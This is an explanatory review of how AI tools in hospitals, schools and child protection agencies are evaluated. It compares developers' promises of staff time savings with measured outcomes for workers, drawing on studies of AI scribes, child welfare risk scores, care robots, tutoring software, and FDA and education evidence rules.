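# Workplace AI in healthcare and education: developers' claims and measured outcomes for workers

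## What worker outcomes are, and what is measured in their place

Hospitals, schools and social services buy AI systems to help staff with many kinds of work. AI scribes draft clinical notes from the conversation during a medical visit. Lesson-planning tools write worksheets and quizzes. Tutoring programs set exercises for pupils and report to the teacher, and risk models score patients or families to help staff decide whom to see first. Developers usually also promise that the product will save staff time and reduce some of their strain.

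Testing that promise requires measuring worker outcomes. A worker outcome is a change in the working life of a person who uses an AI system or works under one, such as a change in their hours or in their chance of still being in the job two years later. These changes are much harder to measure than a system's accuracy on a test, the seconds it needs to produce a document, or the number of staff with an account. When buyers or researchers treat one of these easier numbers as a sign that work has improved, they are using it as a proxy measure, an easily measured substitute for what they want to know.

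### Kinds of worker outcome

The OECD's *Job quality* divides the quality of jobs into earnings, labour market security (roughly, the risk of unemployment and what it costs the worker) and the working environment. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) gives a longer list, drawn up with AI in mind, that includes wages, monitoring, work intensity, stress and burnout, career progression, and who takes the blame when an AI-assisted decision turns out wrong. Most outcomes for workers in hospitals and schools fall into six kinds. The examples are invented, and some describe bad outcomes.

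| Kind | A nurse | A teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Leaves the ward 20 minutes after the shift ends, where it used to be 50 | Marks on two evenings a week, where it used to be four |
| Strain | Gets more alarms per shift and goes home more tired | Starts Monday less exhausted |
| Control | Must justify every departure from the software's order of patients | Can still decide what the class does next |
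| Skill | Still spots a deteriorating patient when the alert system is down | Has never learned to plan a lesson from scratch |
| Pay | Moves up a grade for supervising a monitoring system | Checks AI-made materials for no extra money |
| Staying in the job | Renews the contract | Leaves in the third year |

One outcome can improve while another worsens. If software takes over the easy part of a job, the hours may fall while the remaining work gets harder on average. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* raises this possibility for call centres, where humans may end up with only the calls that the AI could not resolve. Workers' control also seems to change how a tool affects strain. According to the review *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), the same system helps workers who feel that they have the final decision and burdens workers who feel that they don't.

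Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, analysed 2017 survey data from 857 Japanese nursing homes, about a quarter of which had at least one robot. These were task-specific machines from before the chatbot era, mostly lifting aids and sensors that tell staff when a resident has fallen or left the bed. Because homes that buy robots may differ from other homes, they estimated the robots' effect using differences in how many robots each prefecture planned to subsidise. Robots made managers less likely to call staff retention a problem, though the fall in actual turnover was not statistically significant. Robots also raised employment, by about 28% for care workers and 39% for nurses, but the increase came entirely from non-regular jobs, which are less secure, carry fewer benefits and are often part-time. A single score for "effect on workers" would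 have hidden the difference between the retention managers reported and the quality of the new jobs.

### From a good test to a better job

Someone who buys an AI system to help staff is relying on five claims, each of which needs the one before it:

1. The system performs well on a test.
2. Staff use it.
3. It speeds up a task.
4. The working day improves.
5. The worker keeps the benefit.

A hypothetical program drafts comments on pupils' essays. Experienced teachers accept 92% of its comments on the developer's test set. A teacher who marks 60 essays a week, at ten minutes each, gets an account with the program.

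Half of her classes write by hand and the program reads only typed text, so her use rate (the share of eligible tasks in which she uses the tool) is 50%. This halves the benefit, even though the test result was sound. For the 30 typed essays, the program drafts comments within seconds, but she can't tell which 8% of the comments are wrong without reading the essay. The program would save nothing if checking took the full ten minutes. If it takes six, she saves four minutes on each of the 30 essays, or two hours a week.

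Now the rest of the day. The comments are longer than hers were, so more pupils come to ask about them, and the school wants a copy of each in its records system. That costs 75 minutes. Forty-five minutes remain, until the head of department notices that marking has become quicker and gives her a weekly lunch duty of exactly that length. In symbols:

time kept = N × u × (b − a) − w − r

Here N is the number of essays, u the use rate, b and a the minutes per essay before and after, w the minutes of work added elsewhere and r the saved minutes that the employer fills with other work. The time she gains is 60 × 0.5 × (10 − 6) − 75 − 45 = 0 minutes. The saving advertised in the brochure would be four hours, which is four minutes multiplied by 60 essays.

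This sum does not include the 92% accuracy figure. Accuracy affects the result only through other terms. A more reliable program might need less checking (a smaller a), or she might use it more (a larger u). Measuring these effects requires data from teachers at work, which a test set does not contain.

The chain covers only time savings, though, and a worker can gain in other ways even when one of its steps fails. Correcting a draft might take as long as writing from scratch and still be less tiring, but an evaluation that recorded only minutes would show no benefit.

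Danish data suggest that the last links are especially doubtful. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations, including teachers, about the chatbots available in late 2024, and matched the answers to official records of pay and hours. Many workers reported saving time, and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day in workplaces where the employer encouraged use, supplied a chatbot and gave training. Yet two years after ChatGPT's release, average earnings and recorded hours had not changed for users relative to non-users in any of the 11 occupations. 85% of users said they spent the saved time on other job tasks, and fewer than 10% said they spent it on breaks or leisure.

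This is good evidence that time saved on a task did not shorten the recorded working week or raise pay. It is weaker evidence that workers did not benefit at all, because official records probably miss much of the marking that teachers do at home and would not show whether workers had swapped dull tasks for interesting ones.

### Good for whom

Evaluations of workplace AI often report outcomes for patients, pupils and employers as well as, or instead of, outcomes for workers. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, studied doctors at the University of California San Francisco's health system, some of whom had adopted an AI scribe. Compared with non-adopters, adopters' billing rose by 1.81 relative value units (the units US insurers use to price a doctor's work) a week, or about $3,044 a year per doctor. Adopters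 also saw 0.80 more patients a week. This is plainly a gain for the employer, but billing data can't show whether the doctors were using spare capacity or working a fuller week. The health system set no new targets, which favours the first explanation.

Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, point out that an AI scribe that eases a doctor's paperwork can also lead to larger bills by helping to document more diagnoses and more complex visits. They say the extra cost falls on taxpayers, or on employers and workers through higher insurance premiums.

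Changes that benefit staff can also benefit patients or harm them, and the Japanese nursing homes show both outcomes. In a separate study, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2025), Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston found that robot adoption was associated with better staff retention, less use of restraints on residents and fewer pressure ulcers. But mobility robots, which help residents move about independently, were associated with more falls. Lee and colleagues suspect that frail residents were attempting more than was safe.

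A tool can affect workers and the people they serve differently because it moves time, money and risk between them. A nurse may be relieved to spend less time at a bedside, while the patient loses out. In schools, people tend to mistake pupils' outcomes for teachers' outcomes, since evaluations of classroom AI centre on pupils' learning, as Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work*. Better test scores are a good reason to buy a tutoring program, but they don't show whether it changes how much teachers work in the evenings.

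### How researchers measure the effect

Self-reports are what workers say in a survey, diary or interview. They are almost the only source of data on strain and satisfaction, but people misremember how long things took, and some give the answer they think the questioner wants.

An activity log is the time-stamped record that software keeps of what a user does in it. It doesn't rely on anyone's memory, but it covers only work inside that software, and a three-minute gap between clicks might be careful reading or time away from the computer. Researchers differ in how they interpret the logs. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022) reviewed 102 studies and found seven different clock-time windows for "outside normal hours" alone. Only eight of the 102 studies reported validating their measures. All 40 studies that relied solely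 on the software vendors' ready-made measures covered only doctors and advanced practice providers (such as nurse practitioners), so they have no data on ordinary ward nurses or aides.

A before-and-after study measures the same people before a tool arrives and again afterwards. The UK government's guide for makers of digital health products, *Before-and-after study* (2020), warns that the design cannot rule out other causes. A school that measures stress in exam season and again in a quiet month will probably see an improvement with or without new software. Picking the most exhausted nurses for a pilot can also make a tool look effective, because extreme scores tend to move back towards the average on their own. A companion guide, *Quasi-experimental study*, lists this effect as regression towards the mean.

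A randomised trial assigns the tool by chance, so that on average the groups differ only in having it. This is fairly easy with software, because an employer can switch on accounts by lottery or randomise who gets them first. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) recommends considering such designs before any others. Trials usually report the intention-to-treat effect, which is the average effect of being given the tool, including for people who never opened it. This measure is useful to a hospital that pays for a licence for every worker, whether or not they use it.

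When a tool was not randomly assigned, researchers often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time among adopters with the change among non-adopters. Suppose daily paperwork falls from 60 minutes to 50 for nurses with a new tool, and from 58 to 54 for nurses without it. The estimated saving is six minutes, which is the ten-minute fall minus the four minutes that would apparently have gone anyway. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. Holmgren and colleagues used this method for the billing result, and their two groups followed similar paths before adoption. But the doctors chose when to start, and if some signed up because they were about to take on more patients, the estimated effect of the tool would wrongly include the effect of those extra patients.

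All of these studies produce estimates with some error, which researchers usually express as a 95% confidence interval. If a study were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the resulting intervals would contain the true effect. In practice, an interval can be read as the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. *Quantifying the Expectation–Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reports two intervals from a randomised trial of AI scribes with 238 doctors. One scribe, Nabla, cut the time spent in notes by 9.5%, with an interval from a 17.2% cut to a 1.8% cut. The interval excludes zero, so Nabla probably saves some time, though perhaps very little. Microsoft's DAX cut the time by an estimated 1.7%, with an interval from a 9.4% cut to a 5.9% increase.

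That second result does not prove that DAX saves no time, because the data are also consistent with a 9% cut. The Danish result is much stronger evidence of no effect, because Humlum and Vestergaard's confidence intervals rule out average changes in earnings or hours larger than 2%.

### Two claims, two kinds of evidence

A developer's assumption is a belief about a job, or about a tool's benefit in it, that goes into the system or its evaluation without being tested on the people who do the job. The complaint that such assumptions often replace evidence in judging workplace AI combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that evaluators seldom measure worker outcomes. The second is that, when measured, these outcomes differ from what the developer promised.

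Showing that worker outcomes are rarely measured requires choosing a set of evaluations in advance, such as every published trial of AI in nursing over five years, and counting how many measured any worker outcome. A collection of failed products, however damning, can't show this. According to the UK guidance, few impact evaluations of AI interventions exist, and tests against technical benchmarks are a separate activity, but the remark about scarcity dates from July 2025 and concerns government programmes in general. In *From Automation to Augmentation*, 87 of the papers reviewed, or 73%, dealt with workers' wellbeing, so researchers clearly do study how people feel about AI at work. If anything is rare, it is probably the measurement of worker outcomes in evaluations of particular products.

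Showing that promises and results differ requires a promise and a measurement for the same tool, in the same unit, with similar staff. Lobentanzer compares Microsoft's advertised saving of five minutes per encounter for DAX with the trial result above. The comparison is suggestive, but the trial measured time in notes, while the advertisement covered the whole encounter. Such comparisons also reveal little about how common the gap is unless someone chose them without knowing the results. If few products ever get a proper test of their effects on workers, the tested ones may be unusual, perhaps because confident sellers volunteer for trials or because researchers choose products with the boldest advertising.

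## How developers' picture of a job becomes the measure of success

A developer has to decide what a job consists of before building software to help with it, and that decision usually determines what tests of the software will measure. The anthropologist Diana Forsythe studied how this happened among the builders of expert systems, early AI programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement using rules the builders had drawn from the specialist. In *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993), she reported that the builders left social and maintenance activities out of what they called "work", even when they described their own jobs.

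The builders studied the specialists in the same way, so the finished systems contained only part of what the specialists knew and tended to fail on real cases. People in the field called this falling off the "knowledge cliff" and treated it as a technical problem. Forsythe thought the builders' unexamined assumptions were part of the cause.

Suppose developers are building a program to decide which patients a ward nurse should see first, and they ask a nurse how she decides. She describes blood pressure and temperature. She doesn't mention asking the cleaner which patients seemed unwell that morning, because neither she nor the developers think of that chat as part of the decision. The developers then build a program that doesn't use the cleaner's remarks, and they test it on cases that include only blood pressure and temperature. It could match the nurse on every test case and still do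 worse than her on the ward.

### AI failure loops

In *AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work*, Kawakami and colleagues argue that developers still make this mistake, most easily in jobs whose skill other people underrate. The paper, forthcoming in *Big Data & Society*, covers social workers, home health aides and schoolteachers in the United States. Women hold about 85% of the jobs in social work and home care and 77% of those in teaching. Occupations with more women pay less and have lower status, even after accounting for education.

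The researchers compared published accounts of AI deployments in the three occupations, using academic papers and non-academic reports. They also used their own field notes from more than ten years of work with people in these jobs. When they noticed a recurring pattern, they looked for more literature on it and revised their account. They ended up with six "failure modes".

| Failure mode | What happens | How it feeds the others |
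|---|---|---|
| Expertise misunderstanding | Developers and managers think the job is simpler than it is | They see little need to consult workers, and they test the tool on the simplified job |
| Managerial over worker needs | The tool serves the organisation's targets | Managers and higher-status staff speak for the workers during design |
| Design exclusion | Workers have little or no say in the design | Nobody corrects the wrong picture of the job |
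| Inappropriate evaluation | The test favours the tool and omits much of the work | Workers look less skilled than they are |
| Forced use | Workers cannot refuse the tool | Developers have little reason to find out what is wrong with it |
| Unwarranted blame | Managers or developers blame workers when the tool disappoints | Faults in the design go unexamined |

The cycle repeats when a failed tool lowers the workers' standing, because the next developer starts with an even poorer picture of the job.

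### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

The paper's most detailed case comes from child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Teachers, relatives and others phone a county hotline to report suspected abuse or neglect. A call screener takes the report, looks up the family's records and runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, introduced in 2016, which gives a risk score from 1 to 20. The screener recommends whether to "screen in" the report for investigation, and a supervisor decides. If the score is 18 or higher, the supervisor must use an override procedure to screen the report out.

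*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes hundreds of pieces of administrative data on the people in each report, such as their criminal history and past contact with child welfare services. Screeners struggle to use all this systematically. The tool's statistical model can condense it into one number, but the developers needed a recorded event for the model to predict. They chose the county's removal of the child from home within two years as a proxy for maltreatment.

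Call screeners answer a different question. Their training and the law require them to judge whether the child is at immediate risk, and they start from what the caller has just said. In an invented case, a neighbour reports that a nine-year-old spends half an hour alone after school. The family has a dozen earlier reports, so the score is 17, but the screener finds no immediate danger and the supervisor screens the report out. Fourteen months later the mother relapses into drug use and the county removes the child. Measured against the tool's target, the score was right and the staff were wrong, but their decision may have been a sound judgement of the danger on the day of the call.

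*AI Failure Loops* reports that managers measured staff against the tool's target by comparing how well workers and the model predicted removals. They used the result to justify introducing the tool, then tracked how closely staff followed its scores. Screeners had to use the tool and feared for their jobs if they disagreed with it too often, so some saved their disagreements for the families who seemed to need them most.

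For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors, and saw why staff disagreed with the tool's scores. Some families seemed to have high scores mainly because separated parents kept reporting each other. In one case, the data behind a high score included a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but the caller had described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative who was not in the tool's data. The model received the current allegation only as a broad category, such as "neglect". An earlier analysis of past decisions in the county had found that staff could reliably detect and override mistaken scores, and these observations help explain how.

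When workers used a form to object to a score, the replies tended to explain why the score was right. "The input does not feel like a two-way street," one worker said. Most of the staff knew very little about how the model worked because the tool's designers and administrators had deliberately withheld that information, fearing that staff would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted. Managers could then easily put complaints down to ignorance. To make up for the missing information, screeners bet informally on what the next score would be.

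The developers sometimes acted on workers' requests, as when they added the allegation category in 2018. The mismatch also arose outside Allegheny. For *A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies*, Farley, Loper and colleagues (2023) interviewed staff at two unnamed county agencies where teams made the screening decisions together. Supervisors in particular valued the tool as a source of extra information and accountability, but staff also complained that it fitted poorly with the content of the reports and with their legal duties.

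### The case for the tool

The county's Department of Human Services lists three different aims: to miss fewer conditions that may lead to maltreatment, to make fewer intrusive investigations where maltreatment is unlikely, and to have screeners use data more consistently (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). It adds that screeners always keep their discretion. None of these aims is a worker outcome, so it would be unfair to say the county broke a promise to make the job easier. But a county that pursues only these aims has no particular reason to find out whether the job became easier or harder.

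The developers dispute the charge that they ignored the people who would use the tool. In *Using a Machine Learning Tool to Support High-Stakes Decisions in Child Protection*, the Centre for Social Data Analytics presents Allegheny as a model of human-centred design and attributes the tool's success to that design and to the agency's leadership. *AI Failure Loops* says the developers asked for screeners' views only after building the model, through narrow surveys that checked whether staff had understood a short training session. Both accounts could be accurate if the developers worked closely with the agency's leaders but much less with its screeners.

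Supporters also argue that the scores reduce bias. StateScoop, a news site about technology in state government, quotes an official who says such tools help workers make less biased decisions than "gut alone". GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) reports that workers' decisions in Allegheny reduced the racial disparities in the tool's scores. These claims are compatible because they use different baselines. Workers with a score may do better than both workers without one and the score alone.

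### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, found something close to this when they tested a similar tool in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. The Centre for Social Data Analytics also built this tool, with the same two-year removal target and 20-point scale. Teams of about five workers discussed each report, and a computer randomly selected which families' scores they could see. The trial followed 4,681 children. Looking at the score was voluntary, but the teams' notes recorded it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

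Grimon and Mills judged the decisions using hospital records, which the developers did not have. This is a much better test than counting removals, because the agency decides which children to remove but not which children turn up in hospital with injuries.

Hospital admissions for injury fell by 21% among children whose scores the teams could see. The 95% confidence interval implied by the published standard error runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, with an interval that only just excludes zero. Investigations did not increase. The tool therefore probably protected some children, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The trial is part of a research programme led by the tool's developers, but Grimon and Mills registered it in advance and a Princeton research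 centre paid for it.

The teams investigated about the same share of families at every score, with or without the tool, so they did not achieve this by obeying the scores. With the tool, they chose different families to investigate, on grounds other than the score. Among the children investigated, the share found to have an injury rose from 6% to about 11%. In their discussion notes, the teams mentioned siblings, custody and the timing of events more often. Grimon and Mills suggest that a quick summary of the family's history freed the teams to think about the new allegation in light of that history.

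An evaluation based on how often these teams agreed with the tool would have recorded a failure. Grimon and Mills also estimate that following the scores alone, or making investigation compulsory above some score, would probably have produced worse results. They had to estimate this because a trial group without human judgement was neither legal nor practical. Their findings support Kawakami and colleagues' view that screeners know things the model does not capture. They also show that a tool with an awkward target can still be useful, provided workers are free to treat it as background information.

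The trial provides much less evidence about the roughly 170 workers who took part. Grimon and Mills found no significant change in how long the teams discussed each report, and they did not measure strain, hours worked or resignations. They suggest that the tool lightened the mental load, based on the discussion notes and the finding that children benefited most in complicated cases. But the teams could have left the same notes if they had found the work just as tiring and done it better.

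*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes another child welfare agency where algorithms created work. Caseworkers who were already short of time had to repair administrative processes that the systems had disrupted. A simpler tool, built around the caseworkers' own decisions, led to better outcomes there, but only after the agency had invested heavily in the conditions for using it properly.

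### Home health aides

Home health aides help elderly and disabled people wash, eat and run their households, and they watch for changes in their health. They work in clients' homes, where doctors and managers rarely see them. *AI Failure Loops* draws on interviews by the researcher Paul Osterman, in which executives and policymakers tended to call aides wonderful people but belittle their skills. Developers have invested in machines that do chores and software that sends aides to the right address, products that seem obvious to someone who pictures an aide as a companion who does chores.

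Several countries have invested heavily in care robots to address staff shortages. A 2022 review of 27 papers, which Kawakami and colleagues cite, found mixed results at best. The robots seldom saved time, because care workers had to operate and maintain them. Another study found that care workers became less satisfied with their jobs and faced new emotional demands.

The lifting aids and sensors in the Japanese nursing homes that Eggleston and colleagues studied seem to have suited staff better, perhaps because such machines help with one strenuous or tedious task and leave the rest of the care to people. Nursing home staff, unlike carers in a client's flat, also have colleagues on hand when a machine breaks down.

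Shift-matching software assigns home health aides to clients. Aides told researchers that the matching did not account for personality and compassion, which affect how well an aide and a client get on. Some expected the software to reduce the little contact they still had with their agency. These are workers' worries rather than measured effects, and evaluators have seldom tested them. A 2022 survey found only nine studies of technology for home health aides.

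### Teachers and tutoring software

An intelligent tutoring system gives each pupil problems at a suitable level and lets the pupil move on after mastering a topic. Its developers picture a teacher who would tutor every child individually if there were time. Tutoring is part of a teacher's job, but teachers also run a class, and much of what happens in a class depends on the pupils studying roughly the same thing.

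Suppose that after three weeks with such a system, some of a teacher's pupils have reached ratios while others are still adding fractions. The software is working as intended, but if the teacher had planned a class discussion of ratios, she must now hold the fast pupils back, leave the slow ones behind, or cancel the discussion. *AI Failure Loops* cites two field studies in which mathematics teachers ran into this conflict between individual pacing and teaching a class together, and eventually abandoned the systems.

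An evaluation of pupils' learning would not record teachers' extra work to hold the class together. School districts and developers do notice low use, but according to Kawakami and colleagues, they often attribute it to teachers being too old, uninterested or incompetent. The district, not the teacher, has usually chosen the product. A district that blames low use on a lack of skill has no reason to ask about the pacing.

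### Who can ignore a tool

Kawakami and colleagues think higher-status workers can escape the loop because they can ignore a bad tool. Judges can disregard COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, without fearing for their jobs. Doctors ignored decision-support software for decades. After hospitals and universities had spent millions on programs that nobody used, researchers began to ask doctors what they wanted. On this view, social workers and home health aides can't show that a tool is bad by ignoring it.

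The maths teachers, however, did send it. The paper's answer is that a refusal by teachers changes little, because districts and developers blame them for it. This is plausible, but it is a different claim, because it implies that the power to refuse would protect workers only if someone learned from the refusal.

Evidence from child protection also complicates the contrast. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, which ran its own trial of a similar tool from February 2019. The meetings covered 207 reports, and teams could see the score for a randomly chosen subset. Workers welcomed scores that matched their own view and dismissed middling ones, which one worker called "useless". When a score contradicted their view, they usually explained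 it away, for example by saying it gave too much weight to old events. The researchers found only two decisions that a score had changed, and no statistical association between scores and decisions.

Child protection workers in Colorado felt free to ignore a score, while workers with nearly the same job in Pennsylvania did not. The most likely reason is that their agencies had different rules. Douglas County told its staff that a score did not require any particular action, whereas Allegheny had an override procedure and tracked agreement. Low status may make it easier for an agency to impose such rules, but an agency can also choose not to. The Colorado evidence is limited because the recordings date from soon after the tool's introduction and the workers knew that researchers were watching. One team also worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision because of the score.

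A score that rarely changes a decision may still affect working time. Teams in Douglas County spent about 12 minutes on each report, and Grimon and Mills note that a separate evaluation of the trial there found that discussion time fell slightly.

The history of medical software has other possible explanations. Doctors' time is expensive and brings in revenue, so a hospital has a financial reason to care whether software wastes it. Consulting doctors also has not guaranteed good products. *AI Failure Loops* says that most AI tools for doctors have failed to bring them value in practice.

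### How far the argument reaches

Kawakami and colleagues chose their three occupations because they had already worked with people in them. Their review was not limited to reports of problems, but it was not systematic and had no fixed rule for which studies to include. Their cases show how a wrong picture of a job can persist through design, testing and complaints, but not how often this happens or what share of AI tools in these occupations work well.

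The cases also can't isolate the effect of low status, since the paper has no equally detailed study of a well-paid, mostly male occupation. Forsythe's findings suggest that status only partly explains the omissions. The system builders she studied were technical professionals, and they left social and maintenance activities out of their descriptions of their own jobs. People may overlook this kind of work in any occupation. Low status would then matter mainly later, when somebody points out the omission and a manager has to decide whether to believe them.

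Most of the systems in the paper also predate large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, so its account of schools is out of date. It relies on a 2023 finding that AI built for teachers, rather than pupils, existed mainly as research prototypes. Schools now buy AI lesson-planning tools, and researchers have run trials of their effect on teachers' time.

In child protection, a language model could read the caller's account of what happened, which the older tools reduced to a category or left out. That might remove one of the screeners' main complaints. But developers would still have to choose what the model should predict, and a newer system trained to predict removals within two years would still predict something different from what screeners have to decide. The older methods also remain in favour with the federal Administration for Children and Families, which promoted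 predictive risk modelling for child welfare agencies in a 2026 issue brief, according to FREOPP, an American think tank.

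## What evaluations count, and what buyers and regulators ask for

No published review seems to have counted how many evaluations of AI in hospitals, schools and social services measured a worker outcome. Several reviews have made similar counts, which suggest that few did, but their categories make the exact share hard to determine.

### Counts of what evaluations measure

The widest count is in *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025). The researchers looked for papers from January 2023 to April 2025 that evaluated agentic AI, meaning systems that work through several steps towards a goal with little human direction. Two reviewers screened 138 papers, and 84 met the criteria. The team then recorded which of four kinds of measure each paper included.

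| Kind of measure | Examples | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Accuracy, task success, speed | 83% |
| Safety and governance | Failure rates, compliance | 53% |
| Human-centred | Trust, usability, workload, satisfaction | 30% |
| Economic | Cost savings, time savings | 30% |

Only 15% of the papers had both a technical and a human-centred measure. Just 5%, or about four papers, followed anything over time.

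Some of the 30% of papers under the human-centred heading measured nothing about workers, because the heading covers a shopper's satisfaction as well as a nurse's workload. It also includes ratings from a language model playing the part of a user, which the reviewers flagged. Some papers outside the 30% may have measured workers' time, because time savings come under the economic heading.

The percentages are also inconsistent. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues found human-centred measures in 57% of industry papers and 34% of academic ones, but reported a total of 30%. If every paper belongs to one group or the other, the total must lie between the two figures. The technical measures have the same problem (87% and 96%, with a total of 83%). Perhaps the totals and the breakdown use different sets of papers. The data support little more than a rough estimate that a minority of papers, perhaps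 a third, include human-centred measures.

Their figures on the quality of the measures may be more telling. Only 18% of the human-centred measures used a validated instrument, such as a questionnaire already tested for reliability, while 72% of the technical measures referred to a formal benchmark. If about 25 papers had a human-centred measure, probably only four or five used one whose results can be compared with those of other studies.

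The evidence in medicine is more lopsided. *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (Bedi et al., 2024) reviewed 519 studies and found that 95% evaluated accuracy, while about 5% looked at practical questions of deployment. Only 5% used data from real patient care. Many of the others tested models on medical exam questions, and such studies can't measure outcomes for workers because they don't observe anyone at work.

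There is very little research on technology for home health aides. In *Understanding the Technological Landscape of Home Health Aides* (2022), Kuo, Cho and colleagues searched four medical databases in October 2020. Out of 8,643 records, they found nine studies of technology intended for aides, published between 2004 and 2018. Most of this technology was not AI in the present sense. For example, one study described a phone-based reporting system and another tested exercise videos on DVD. In seven of the nine studies, aides were one of several groups of intended users.

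Two of the nine studies collected data from aides on how the technology worked for them. One was a usability test with five pairs of aides and clients. The other was a small randomised trial that used established questionnaires to compare the job satisfaction of 17 aides who worked with the exercise DVD and 15 who did not. It was the only one of the nine to measure a worker outcome against a comparison group. None of the nine tracked long-term effects on aides' work.

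Kuo and colleagues also examined 48 phone apps for aides, none of which appeared in any of the nine studies. According to their app store descriptions, 25 apps only monitored aides for the agency, for example by recording their location or when they clocked in. Four only supported aides, with training materials or a way to reach the agency, and 19 did both. The law is probably part of the reason monitoring was more common than support. Congress requires electronic proof of visits for home personal care paid for by Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Agencies therefore needed software that tracked aides, but no similar rule required them to buy software that helped aides.

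The fullest comparison of developers' claims with evidence for schools is Holmes (2023), *The Unintended Consequences of Artificial Intelligence and Education*. It sorted more than 150 products into 24 types and compared the benefits that developers claim for each type with the "robust, independent evidence at scale". Developers of adaptive tutoring systems, learning apps and chatbots all claimed to reduce teachers' workload. Holmes found very limited evidence for any of these claims, and listed a heavier workload for teachers among the risks of learning apps, because somebody has to manage the apps and fit them into lessons.

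This is an expert's judgement rather than a count of studies. Holmes found the products by following references and searching the web, didn't report how many studies he had examined for each type, and repeated nearly the same sentence about missing evidence throughout. The work was published by Education International, a federation of teachers' unions with its own interest in the question. It dates from October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, so it can't cover later trials of lesson-planning tools.

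Research can involve teachers without measuring much about their work. In a more recent tally, *Fluency Without Evidence* (Zahra, Wang and colleagues, 2026) listed five recent papers on generative AI in education from CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers. None measured what learners gained. Three focused on teachers or instructors, covering their experience of AI tutors, their use of a tool for building simulations, and their expectations about AI and inequality. Such research can help designers, but teachers' opinions of a tool don't measure how it affected their working week. Zahra and colleagues chose the five papers to introduce their own experiment, so the tally is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

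### What the counts leave out

All of these reviews cover published work or public descriptions, but most use of AI in hospitals and schools never leads to a publication. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not represent industry, because companies keep their evaluation methods private.

Hospitals run their own tests. Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals*, analysed a 2023 survey in which about 65% of hospitals reported using predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked it for bias. Probably few of these tests were published in journals. The figures don't include how many hospitals also checked the effect on staff.

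It is hard to say whether including unpublished evaluations would raise or lower the share that survey workers. Suppose 100 hospitals try a tool, 60 survey their nurses about it, and ten publish a paper. If three of the ten papers include the nurse survey, a reviewer will report 30% when the true figure is 60%. But hospitals that survey their nurses may also be more likely to publish, in which case the published share would be too high.

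Similarly, a school district might ask its teachers whether a planning tool saved them time and use the answers to decide on a renewal without publishing them. Counts of published evaluations therefore give a fair picture of the evidence an outside buyer can consult before signing a contract, but they are a poor guide to what existing customers know.

### What regulators and public bodies require

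Rules about evidence could make up for the lack of published studies, but they mostly protect patients and pupils rather than workers. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that counts as a medical device, such as a program that checks brain scans for signs of a stroke. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. If the technology differs in important ways, the manufacturer must show that the new device is "as safe and effective as a legally marketed device".

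FDA regulations define effectiveness by results for patients. A device is effective if, in "a significant portion of the target population", its use "will provide clinically significant results". A program that made radiologists' days longer could pass this test if the scans were read correctly.

Even when the FDA considers time, its concern is patients. Its rule for software that moves urgent scans to the front of the queue requires evidence of effective triage, such as a shorter wait before a clinician reviews those scans. A hospital could shorten that wait while its radiologists read the same number of scans in the same hours and were interrupted more often. The FDA also expects manufacturers of some devices to test whether the intended users can operate them without dangerous mistakes. These tests are the closest it comes to studying workers, and the outcome they measure is the number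 of errors.

Many products sold on a promise of saving staff time don't face even these requirements. The FDA often requires no evidence of benefit for the products sold with the most direct promises to staff. In 2016 Congress excluded software "for administrative support of a health care facility" from the definition of a medical device. It also excluded some decision-support software, provided clinicians can "independently review the basis" for its recommendations. Vendors have generally sold AI scribes in the United States as documentation tools, without FDA clearance.

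For US schools, the main rule is the Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015, which sorts evidence into four tiers.

| Tier | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| Strong | At least one well-run experiment, such as a randomised trial |
| Moderate | At least one well-run quasi-experiment, which compares groups that nobody assigned by chance |
| Promising | At least one well-run correlational study that adjusts for differences between the groups |
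| Demonstrates a rationale | Research suggesting that the product is likely to work, and continuing efforts to study its effects |

The first three tiers require a statistically significant effect on "student outcomes or other relevant outcomes". The other outcomes can include effects on teachers. Federal grant regulations define a relevant outcome as one that the project is designed to improve, so a district that bought a planning tool to reduce teachers' evening work could reasonably count a trial that measured planning time. But the wording doesn't require a district to consider effects on teachers when the product is for pupils. A tutoring program could qualify for the strong tier by raising test scores, even if every teacher in the trial had to work an extra hour a week to keep it running.

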